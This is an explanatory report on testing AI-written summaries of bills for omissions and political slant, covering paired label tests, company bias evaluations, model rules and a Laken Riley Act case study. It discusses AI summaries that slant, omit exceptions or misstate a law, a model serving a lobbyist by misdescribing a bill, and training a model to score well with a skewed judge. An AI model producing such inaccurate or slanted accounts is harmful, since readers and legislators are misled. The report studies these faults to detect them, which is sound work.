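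For now, software can point out possible omissions, but a person should make the final decision about them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach to witness testimony, showing human checkers possible omissions and unsupported claims. For bills, even a plain text search for "except", "does not apply", "notwithstanding" and "ceases to have effect" would help. A reviewer could then decide whether the summary needs each passage found. On the landlord bill, this search would find both the exception and the expiry date. It would miss an exception inside a definition, such as a clause that defined "landlord" as someone with five or more units, so the reviewer should read the definitions in full.

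## Testing whether a model's summary is slanted

A summary can pass a claim-level check and still favour one side. Suppose a committee holds a hearing on the invented landlord bill. A tenants' union and a landlords' association make three points each, and a model summarises the hearing like this:

> Ten days is too little time for most families to find a new home, and shelters are already full. The tenants' union explained that courts can already speed up urgent cases. The landlords' association claimed that its members lose money while they wait.

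Someone said each of these things at the hearing, so a checker who only looks for a matching passage will approve them all. But readers of the summary will probably decide that the union had the better case. The summary is slanted in five ways, and each needs its own test.

| Source of slant | What the summary does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The union "explained" but the association "claimed" | Hide the names, show readers one sentence at a time and ask which side the writer favours |
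| Selection | It includes all three of the union's points and one of the association's | List each side's points before reading the summary, then count how many it includes |
| Order | The union comes first | Reverse the order of the witnesses in the source and have the model summarise it again |
| Attribution | The opening sentence presents the union's opinions as facts | Check that every opinion has a named holder |
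| Space | The union gets 31 of the 43 words | Compare each side's share of the summary with its share of the source |

If the association moves to the front when its witness speaks first, the model is probably just following the source's order. If the union stays in front, the summary may be slanted toward the union's arguments. The word count also needs a baseline. If the union spoke for 40 minutes of a 50-minute hearing, it had 80% of the time, so 72% of the summary would be slightly less than its share.

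### Counting partisan phrases

Software can partly check a summary's wording for slant. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares models' writing with two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases, one typical of Democrats in Congress and the other of Republicans. The method comes from a 2010 study of news outlets. In that study, left-leaning outlets tended to use phrases like "Iraq war" and right-leaning outlets phrases like "war on terror". *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) uses a similar score, from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative, based on congressional speeches from 2021. That score agreed only modestly with seven other measures of slant.

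Phrase counts are easy to compute, and anyone can see why a text got its score, but they don't suit bill summaries very well. A summary that gives the official name of the Death Tax Repeal Act will look Republican no matter how carefully the analyst wrote the rest. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) finds that models trained on speeches in Congress transfer poorly to television news, so they may not transfer well to summaries either. The paper describes a more general measure from earlier research, the probability that a listener with no prior expectation could correctly guess a speaker's party from a short passage. A probability of 50% means the guess is no better than chance.

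Removing slanted words automatically is riskier than finding them. In an example from *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025), a right-leaning article reported that President Biden had cancelled a trip amid "stalled negotiations over Democrats' infrastructure legislation". The paper treats "stalled" as slanted because it suggests a lack of control. In the program's neutral version, Biden cancels the trip "amid a partisan divide over federal funding and an extension to the debt ceiling". This sounds calmer but describes a different dispute, so the program may have removed a mild slant and added an error.

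### A paired test with 100 bills

A paired test gives a model two inputs that differ only in political direction or label, and compares the outputs. For example, a tester could have a model summarise each of 100 bills twice, changing only whether the sponsor is listed as a Democrat or a Republican. Raters then score every summary from −2 (it makes the bill look much worse than the text warrants) to +2 (much better), with 0 for no slant. For each bill, the tester subtracts the score of the Republican version from that of the Democratic version.

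Say that 45 bills score higher with the Democratic label, 35 of them by one point and ten by two. Another 21 score lower, 17 by one point and four by two, and 34 score the same. The mean difference is then 0.3 in the Democrats' favour. The standard deviation, which describes how widely the differences scatter around their mean, is 1.0. Dividing it by the square root of the number of bills gives the standard error:

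1.0 / √100 = 0.1

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.1 to 0.5. Because the interval excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the model is probably reacting to the label.

A difference of 0.3 is less than a third of one step on the scale, and nobody would notice it in a single summary. It would matter more to a service that publishes thousands of summaries a year. The tester would need far more bills to detect a smaller slant, about 800 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1.

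The test is convincing because it uses the same bills in both groups. If the tester had compared 100 real Democratic bills with 100 real Republican ones, the bills would also have differed in subject, length and ambition, any of which could have caused the gap.

The raters shouldn't know which label the model saw, so the tester has to remove any mention of the sponsor from the summaries. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models on political texts, takes a similar precaution with party statements. It replaces each party's name with a placeholder, makes every statement four to six sentences long, and keeps the original emotional tone. Equalising length makes sense for a model's inputs but not for its summaries, because extra space for one side is part of what the test is meant to detect.

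Models also give different answers to the same request, so the tester should have the model summarise some bills twice with the same label to see how much of the variation is noise. Results by subject are also useful, because a slant of +0.6 on 50 housing bills and −0.6 on 50 policing bills would average to zero.

*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), the closest published experiment, replaced Joe Biden's name with Donald Trump's in news articles and compared the summaries. The summarisers of the time gave Trump less emphasis than Biden in the same article, and presented him more as an individual distinct from his administration. But swapping presidents can make an article false or odd, so a model might reasonably summarise it differently. Changing a sponsor's party seldom causes this problem, since members of either party could have introduced most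 bills.

### What changing the label misses

A model slanted towards tenants might write "strips renters" no matter who sponsors the landlord bill. Both copies would then score −1, so the difference would be zero and the model would pass.

To catch this, the tester has to reverse what the bill does, for example by raising the notice period from 10 days to 30. The exception for landlords with fewer than five units prevents an exact reversal, because it lets their tenants keep the longer notice in the original bill but would deny it to them in the reversed one. The tester therefore has to change either the exception's wording or its effect on those tenants.

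Real bills are harder to compare with their opposites. H.R. 1078 repeals the federal 30-day notice rule by striking one subsection. A bill that did the opposite would have to contain the whole rule, including which landlords it covers, so a good summary of it would probably be longer. Some bills, such as those that name post offices, have no opposite.

When only the label changes, the two summaries should be equally favourable, so any consistent gap is a fault. Some of the gap may be justified when the bill itself is reversed, and having careful analysts summarise both bills can help estimate how much. If their summaries differ by 0.2 on the raters' scale and the model's differ by 0.5, only the extra 0.3 counts against the model. It would also help to have people from both parties approve each pair of bills before the test.

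### Who gets left out of a debate summary

Most experiments on slanted summaries use debates, news or public comments, where a model has to divide limited space between speakers. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to a given speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. Three experts checked the extractions for 30 speakers and found them accurate in 96% of their judgements.

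Scoring each speaker separately matters because ordinary measures can miss when a summary swaps speakers' opinions. Cunningham and colleagues invented a short debate about buying doughnuts and scored summaries of it. A standard similarity score gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions and 0.62 to a faithful paraphrase. When they scored each speaker separately, the swapped summary got 0.50 and the paraphrase got 0.56.

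When speakers spoke in the debate had a large effect on how well the summaries represented them. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, represented late speakers best and often left out the middle of the debate entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected. Its plots suggest no effect, but the statistical analysis finds a modest disadvantage for later speakers. This can have political consequences even if the model has no political preference, because party leaders often speak early and backbenchers later.

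Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't fix this, but dividing the work into steps helped. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, then combined the entries under each heading across all the speeches, and then wrote the final summary. A service could do the same with the public comments on a bill.

The summaries also favoured left-of-centre parties. This was clearest in the Claude models, and it appeared in Phi-4 once the new method had reduced the effect of speaking order. The gap arose mainly because the summaries left out less of what left-of-centre speakers said. This is worrying, but the comparison adjusted only for speaking order. Those speeches may have been easier to condense if, for instance, they contained more concrete proposals. Speakers of less common languages also fared worse, even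 when the models worked from official English translations, which may have lost some of the meaning.

### Fairness in summaries of news and opinions

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026, *When Bigger Isn't Better*) had 13 open models summarise sets of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They measured how many of each summary's sentences had a neutral tone, how evenly the summary represented the three leanings, and how closely its mix of leanings matched that of the articles. They also measured how many of the articles' people and organisations the summary mentioned, and whether it kept the articles' tone towards the main ones.

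Two of these measures, equal treatment and proportional treatment, can conflict. If a model summarizes three left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article, equal treatment means a 50–50 split between left and right, while proportional treatment means 75–25. A service has to choose between them before testing. On the neutral-tone measure, a summary will lose marks for accurately reporting harsh criticism.

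The models gave centrist views too little space and partisan content too much, and the largest model in each family was usually not the fairest. Instructions to be fair changed the tone and balance of the summaries, though the results varied by model. In all three families, these instructions also reduced the number of people and organisations mentioned and barely affected the tone towards individuals. A summary can therefore sound fairer while containing less information. These findings depend on ratings of whole outlets, so a balanced article in a partisan newspaper would have had the wrong label.

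Unlike in the parliamentary debates, changing the order of the articles made no significant difference. This may be because each set of articles had fewer than 5,000 words and articles about one event repeat many of the same facts. Dropping one may therefore hardly change the scores, whereas dropping a speaker from a debate removes that person's argument. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found only a small preference for the start of product reviews and interviews. The average similarity between summary and source was 0.828–0.860 for the beginning of the source and 0.822–0.842 for the middle. However, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which sorting tweets by dialect could make summaries favour whichever group came first.

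Summaries can also easily leave out minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought theirs was a minority view. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. Part of that gap is fair, because a view held by one person in 50 shouldn't get as much space as one held by half. But if the summary omits the minority view entirely, an official reading it may conclude that nobody objected.

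Models can also preserve some parts of an argument better than others. *ARC* (2025) found that summaries of long legal texts covered conclusions better than the rest of the argument, including in a comparison that adjusted for position in the text. A summary of a committee report with the same imbalance would cover what each party wants better than its reasons for wanting it.

One possible remedy is to generate several summaries and pick the fairest. Huang and colleagues had the largest model in each family choose, which improved one measure for Llama, changed little for Qwen and made most measures worse for Gemma. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports better results from ranking several drafts, after testing which automatic scores measure coverage and faithfulness well. It is right to test the scores first, because using a bad one to choose among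 ten drafts can easily make the summary worse.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political answers

AI companies have mostly tested how their models answer political questions. Much of the earlier research used political quizzes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that one 2024 study gave 11 such quizzes to 24 models and found that most of their answers were left of centre. It argues that quizzes designed for people don't measure what a model does in practical work. The companies' tests are closer to real use, but they don't focus on summaries either.

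OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's slant, give personal opinions, cover one side more than the other, or refuse without good reason. Uneven coverage, the fault most relevant to summaries, was one of the three most common. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

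OpenAI wrote the definitions and the model answers, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models under test. The company also has an obvious interest in telling customers that its newest product is the least biased. Its most striking figure is that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly one political answer in ten could still be biased.

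Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is a paired test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an argument in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused. The scores for even-handedness were:

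| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's own grader ranked two competitors ahead of Claude, which is mildly reassuring. However, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual background instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, which may have affected the ranking. Anthropic also published the test at a politically useful time. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration was then stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

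A high score on this test doesn't show that a model writes neutral summaries. Two equally one-sided essays can get the highest score for even-handedness, as they should if a user asked for persuasive essays. But someone who asks for a summary of a bill wants one account that both sides could accept.

Later Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October the company reported 99% for its three newest models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site couldn't find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for those scores. It ran its own test of two Claude models with 36 pairs and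 a judge from another company, and the judge rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 82% and 98%. Once most models score above 95%, Anthropic's original test can't show much about which is better, so the company needs a harder one.

Academic researchers have no product to sell, so their tests are a useful comparison. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on 77 kinds of writing task covering 107 Swedish political issues. It classified just over 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. No party benefited consistently. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. Most models stayed near the political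 middle, but that is not quite the same as neutrality, since a bill summary shouldn't take even a centrist position on taxes.

### Can a model judge slant?

Both companies used models as graders. In Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But graders that agree can still be wrong, and two models that learned from similar writing may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A grader could likewise pass a polite summary with almost no content.

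*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a more worrying weakness when models classified news articles. They often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A model with these errors, if used to judge summaries, would overreport slant to the left and miss most of the slant to the right. A developer who trained another model to score well with this judge could therefore push that model's summaries to the right.

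Better checks on the judge are possible. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* compares GPT-4o's ratings with people's, separately for programmes broadcast before and after the model's training data ends. If the model had only been repeating what others wrote about a programme, its ratings should have matched people's less closely for the later ones. For bill summaries, a simpler check is to give the judge pairs of summaries known to slant in opposite directions and see whether it detects both slants equally often.

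### What readers notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked readers instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least.

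One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged the answer left-leaning. It both expressed an opinion and left out opposing arguments, and readers could notice the omission because they already knew the usual arguments.

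Readers' ratings are a good test of a bill summary's wording, but readers usually don't know what the summary has left out. Their ratings are therefore a poor test of whether it is slanted in which provisions it covers, unless they also see the bill or a list of its main provisions.

This limits what we can conclude from the study's most encouraging result. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words like "balance" and "complex", which may sound fair but would add no information to a bill summary. When Cunningham and colleagues used a similar one-line instruction, it did not change which speakers their summaries included. A simple instruction may therefore make a summary sound more neutral without improving what it covers.

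Hall acknowledges that readers may see a correct statement as slanted or an incorrect one as neutral. He also said in 2025 that surveys of this size were too expensive to run regularly and that AI couldn't yet predict the results accurately. A service could run a much smaller survey, asking a few dozen readers from each party to score a sample of its summaries.

### Can an accurate summary change opinions?

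In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether slant affects readers when the facts are right. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries, while others read accurate GPT-4o summaries written with no political instruction or with a liberal or conservative framing. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

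| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The shift produced by GPT-4o's ordinary summary is the most important result, because nobody had asked for a slant.

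The effects are small, at one to two tenths of a point, and the participants gave their opinions straight after reading. The Wikipedia text used for comparison isn't perfectly neutral, so the experiment can't show how far either version was from neutral. A vivid story about a strike may well affect people more than two sentences about eviction notices. Still, a tenth of a point could matter if millions of people read summaries with the same slant.

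Labelling a slanted summary as AI-generated is probably a poor substitute for removing the slant. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved people's views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and labelling them as AI-written rather than human-written made no significant difference. Those messages were meant to persuade, which a bill summary isn't, so the evidence for summaries is indirect.

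*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, on questions where they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party. This supports the worry of CRS's managers that members would stop listening to analysts they thought partisan. If a service gets a reputation for slant, readers may dismiss its accurate summaries too.

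### Partisan readers as judges

The obvious objection to asking partisans is that people with strong views tend to think balanced coverage favours their opponents, which psychologists call hostile media perception. There is less evidence about how this affects judgements of AI writing. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a review of 47 studies, found that only nine had tested what makes readers' reactions vary. Those nine most often examined factors such as political identity and prior attitudes, which seemed more likely to influence reactions when the subject was politically charged.

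Hostile media perception predicts that Republicans will see a lean to the left and Democrats a lean to the right. But in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats also saw a lean to the left, towards their own party. Simple partisan suspicion can't explain that, so the agreement is good evidence that the answers favoured Democratic views.

A paired test reduces the problem further. If a rater scores every summary half a point too liberal, that error disappears when the tester subtracts one version's average score from the other's. For this to work, each rater should score equal numbers of summaries with each label, but never both versions of the same bill.

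Testers should also report the scores from Democratic and Republican raters separately. In the 100-bill test, the average difference of 0.3 could come from an average of 0.2 among Democratic raters and 0.4 among Republican raters. Both groups would then see a lean in the same direction, and the developer should look for its cause. The same average could also come from −0.3 and 0.9. The two groups would then disagree about which side benefits, and someone would need to read the summaries they scored most differently.

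Raters' full agreement that a sentence favours one side isn't enough reason to rewrite it, because a true statement can also favour one side. Raters should mark which side a sentence favours, and someone with the source should separately check whether the source supports the sentence and whether readers need it. For example, CRS's statement that the 30-day notice rule remains in effect should stay in even if readers from both parties say it helps tenants.

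## Writing a specification for model summaries

Reviewers can agree on which side a sentence favours and still disagree about whether to change it, so they need written rules. AI companies and the US government have rules on political neutrality for models, but these are meant for every kind of conversation and leave open most of the choices in a bill summary.

### Existing rules for models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI organises the current version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the first, "faithfulness to human intent", as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. This differs from faithfulness to a source. If a lobbyist asks for a summary that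 makes the invented landlord bill sound harmless, a model can serve the lobbyist's intent while misdescribing the bill.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October 2025 version, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then a developer's instructions, then a user's, and last the guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI gives political discussion as an example of a subject that needs an overridable default. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October 2026 version with an earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so neutrality is probably still a default. An overridable default is right for a chatbot, since a user may want help with a one-sided speech. But a legislative research service can't let a user's request change its account of a bill, so it should give its rules as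 developer instructions, which outrank the user's.

Some of OpenAI's other rules are more relevant to summarising. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the February 2025 version barred models from steering users through selective emphasis or omission. But every summary omits something, and a general ban doesn't specify which omissions mislead. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists another rule from that version, that models should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content. This rule helps a model decide whether to summarise an offensive speech, but not what to put in the summary. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A false statement in a document is a slightly different problem from a false premise in a question, because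 the summary still has to report what the document contains.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company calls *Claude's constitution* the final authority on its vision for the model, but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Anthropic had announced more specific political rules two months earlier. Fortune reports that Claude's standing instructions tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terminology, and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes this test if it can describe a position so well that the position's supporters would accept the description as their own.

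Anthropic also rewards neutral answers in training, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. These answers can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", which The Decoder interprets as a concession to current political demands in the United States. One line doesn't prove that interpretation, but such a line would be out of place in a summary of most bills. An answer that a company rewards as neutral therefore isn't necessarily a good model for a bill summary.

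The US government has rules for the models it buys. President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025, and his budget director, Russell Vought, issued guidance on it that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools, and that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

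The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because most slant in summaries is probably accidental. If a model's summaries favour tenants only because its training examples did, it is unclear whether the developer has broken the rule.

Vought requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to let staff report outputs that violate them. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of paired tests, or for features that cite sources. But Vought sets no pass mark for any test. The Department of Energy (2026) has since included these requirements in guidance for its own contracts. Vought's guidance covers executive agencies, so it doesn't bind CRS, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

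None of these rules specifies which version of a bill a model should summarise, whether it should look up the law the bill amends, or which provisions it should leave out. CRS's own rules do cover the version and the effect on existing law. A model that follows the advice to use neutral terminology still has to choose a word for the people termed "aliens" in immigration law.

### Is neutrality possible?

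Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that nobody can be fully neutral, meaning that they favour no viewpoint over another. In their view, every stance is political, even a moderate one, and silence tends to help the stronger side. Valuing neutrality is itself not neutral, because it means valuing tolerance and civility. It is also impossible to confirm that a writer has been neutral, because a text's consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. For models, people with opinions produce and select the training data, and because outputs vary randomly, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

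Most of this argument applies better to questions about politics than to summaries. Whether the landlord bill exempts small landlords doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of landlords, and a checker can compare a summary with the bill without knowing the writer's intentions or how readers will vote. The argument is much stronger when applied to which provisions a summary includes and what words it uses. A 200-word summary of a 300-page bill omits nearly everything, and any ranking of provisions depends on a view of what matters.

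Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Some of these suit bill summaries much better than others.

| Approximation | What it means | For a bill summary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Useless, since the reader still has to read the bill |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | "The bill amends the Rental Housing Act" is safe but tells readers almost nothing |
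| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Good for disputed effects, but creates false balance about what the text does |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | Rewriting the biased sentence is better |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats users and topics alike, whatever their politics | A good fit, and a paired test can check it |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | Two members would get different accounts of one bill |
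| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Useful if the service publishes its audit results |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Little help to someone who reads only one summary |

Fisher and colleagues also tested how several models answered questions. GPT-4o gave a range of views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave a range of views on 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they wanted models to answer directly. The models are old, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, with 75% agreement in a small human check. Still, the result illustrates how a model that has learned to present all sides may do so even when the bill settles the question.

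They concede that a narrower neutrality may be possible, in which the justification for a rule doesn't depend on a particular idea of the good life. A research service can aim for this by including a provision in a summary because it affects many people or changes the law substantially, never because it is a good or bad idea.

### Ten draft rules

The following ten rules are a draft proposal for bill summaries. The first nine apply to the summary itself, and the last applies to the service that publishes it.

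| Rule | Basis | Test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version: give the version and its date in the first sentence, and summarise only that text | CRS labels its summaries by version and date, but a label is easy to lose in copying | Pass or fail: both match the stored text | Software |
| Scope: describe what the text would do, and report arguments only on request, in a separate paragraph | CRS and the Commons Library do these two jobs differently, and "summarise neutrally" could mean either | Pass or fail: the description contains no motive, praise or blame | A judge model, with an editor for doubtful cases |
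| Existing law: state what the law already requires where the text changes it | Courts in Arizona, Missouri and Utah faulted false claims of novelty | Pass or fail for each claim, against the bill and the law it amends | A judge model, then a legal analyst |
| Key provisions and exceptions: state whom the text covers, what it changes, when it starts and ends, and the main exceptions, citing sections | Missouri's judges insisted on the twelve-week limit, and models often miss rare items in long files | Graded: coverage of a list that two analysts made beforehand, with a fail for missing anything both called essential | Two analysts |
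| Contested terms: describe the legal category exactly, and give the statute's own term once, marked as such | The Arizona dispute over "unborn human being" and CRS's treatment of "alien" | Graded: readers mark which side each term favours | A panel from both parties |
| Attribution: name the holder of every opinion, including those in titles and headings | The heading "Clarification" in H.R. 1078 | Pass or fail: each opinion has a holder who really expressed it | A judge model, with a person checking a sample |
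| Disputed effects: keep forecasts out of the description, and on request give the forecaster, the figure and the main objection | The dispute over how many evictions the notice rule prevents | Pass or fail for sources, graded for the weight each view gets | A subject specialist |
| False statements: attribute a false claim to the source and correct it, citing the text or an official record | The committee report that credited the CARES Act to the wrong administration | Graded: how many planted false claims the model corrects, and how many true ones it wrongly "corrects" | A subject specialist |
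| Uncertainty: flag unclear text, conflicting rulings and missing documents | Courts disagree about the eviction notice rule | Graded: withhold the amended law from some bills, then count missing and needless flags | A legal analyst |
| Correction: date each correction, keep the old version, and write a new summary when the text changes | Minnesota keeps old versions, and the Commons Library corrects factual errors | Pass or fail: the service fixes a reported error within two working days | An outside auditor |

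Version labels, accounts of existing law and claim-level checks are established practice. The two-day deadline, the planted false claims and the withheld laws are new suggestions. Nobody appears to have tested the ten rules together, so a service should try them on old bills before relying on them.

The rules can also conflict, especially when space is short. When they do, a model should put accuracy first, then coverage of the essential provisions, then neutral wording, then the word limit. Coverage comes before wording because a missing exception is harder for readers to notice than a loaded adjective.

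The rule on false statements needs a limit, because a model can be wrong when it corrects a source. The model should correct a claim only where it can cite the bill, the law or an official record. Otherwise it should attribute the claim without correcting it.

### The Laken Riley Act

Congress passed the Laken Riley Act in January 2025. It is named after a Georgia nursing student whose killer was in the country unlawfully. Section 2 of the enacted text, U.S. Congress' *Laken Riley Act* (2025), requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to detain certain people who are arrested for or charged with any of several crimes. Section 3 lets state attorneys general sue over federal immigration decisions. The act is only a few pages long, but it is a hard test because the parties dispute it, it amends existing law and the Senate changed it before passage.

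OurCongress' *Laken Riley Act* reproduces a CRS summary that lists the crimes as burglary, theft, larceny and shoplifting. CRS labelled this summary "Introduced in Senate" and dated it 6 January 2025. The signed law also covers assault of a law enforcement officer and any crime that results in death or serious bodily injury. Two Republican senators, John Cornyn and Joni Ernst, proposed these additions, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *President Trump Signs U.S. Senator Katie Britt’s Laken Riley Act into Law*.

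CRS may have summarised the final text later, but its first summary had already spread. On the day of the signing, Axios' *What to know about the Laken Riley Act* (2025) listed only the four original crimes and attributed a CRS phrase about state lawsuits to "the bill text". Congressional Digest's *The Laken Riley Act* reprints the CRS paragraph under the line "The new law expands detention and state powers". CRS had labelled its summary correctly, but the opening sentence began "This bill requires" and gave no date. An opening such as "As introduced on 6 January 2025, this bill would require" is harder to reuse by mistake.

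About two-thirds of the CRS summary's roughly 240 words cover state lawsuits, while most news accounts led with detention. CRS's emphasis is defensible because section 3, on lawsuits, is much longer than section 2, on detention. Bill Sponsor's *Laken Riley Act* lists a failed Senate amendment to remove the lawsuit provisions, which also suggests that senators thought them important. But the CRS summary omits the duty to issue a detainer, a request that another authority hold someone for DHS.

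The omission of section 3(f) is more serious. Its heading is "Limit on Injunctive Relief", but it exempts three of the five kinds of state lawsuit from "Paragraph (1)", an existing rule that generally stops courts below the Supreme Court from blocking detention and removal laws, except as applied to an individual. So section 3(f) lifts a limit, and a model summary based on the heading would state the opposite. Britt's office mentions only the two additions to the list of crimes, so the detainer duty and section 3(f) were probably in the bill that CRS summarised.

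CRS also didn't mention what the law already required. JURIST's *US Congress passes bill requiring detention of undocumented immigrants* (2025) explains in one sentence that immigration law already provided for detaining people charged with more serious crimes, such as murder. But JURIST reports that the act keeps people "in jail pending trial", which confuses criminal custody with immigration detention. Checking each claim against the amended law should catch this error.

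The act's coverage is more complicated than either account suggests. It applies to people who are inadmissible under three paragraphs of immigration law, which mainly concern entering without inspection, using fraud to seek immigration benefits, and lacking valid entry documents. CRS omits fraud and uses "unlawfully present" for the first category. Many readers would take that phrase to include people who overstayed a valid visa, but the paragraph on entering without inspection doesn't usually cover them.

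### AI summaries of the act

The AI summary on the website BillTrack50 includes the detainer duty and the later additions. But it describes the act as "strengthening immigration enforcement" and says it covers people "charged with or convicted of" the listed crimes, leaving out people arrested but not charged. Opponents object strongly to detention without a conviction, so this omission makes the act sound milder.

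Quiver Quantitative's *S. 5*, also AI-generated, has a worse error. It says the Secretary of Homeland Security will have to "obtain judicial review" if state attorneys general contest visa decisions. The act contains no such duty but lets a state sue the Secretary of State for failing to stop issuing certain visas, so the summary gets both the official and the procedure wrong.

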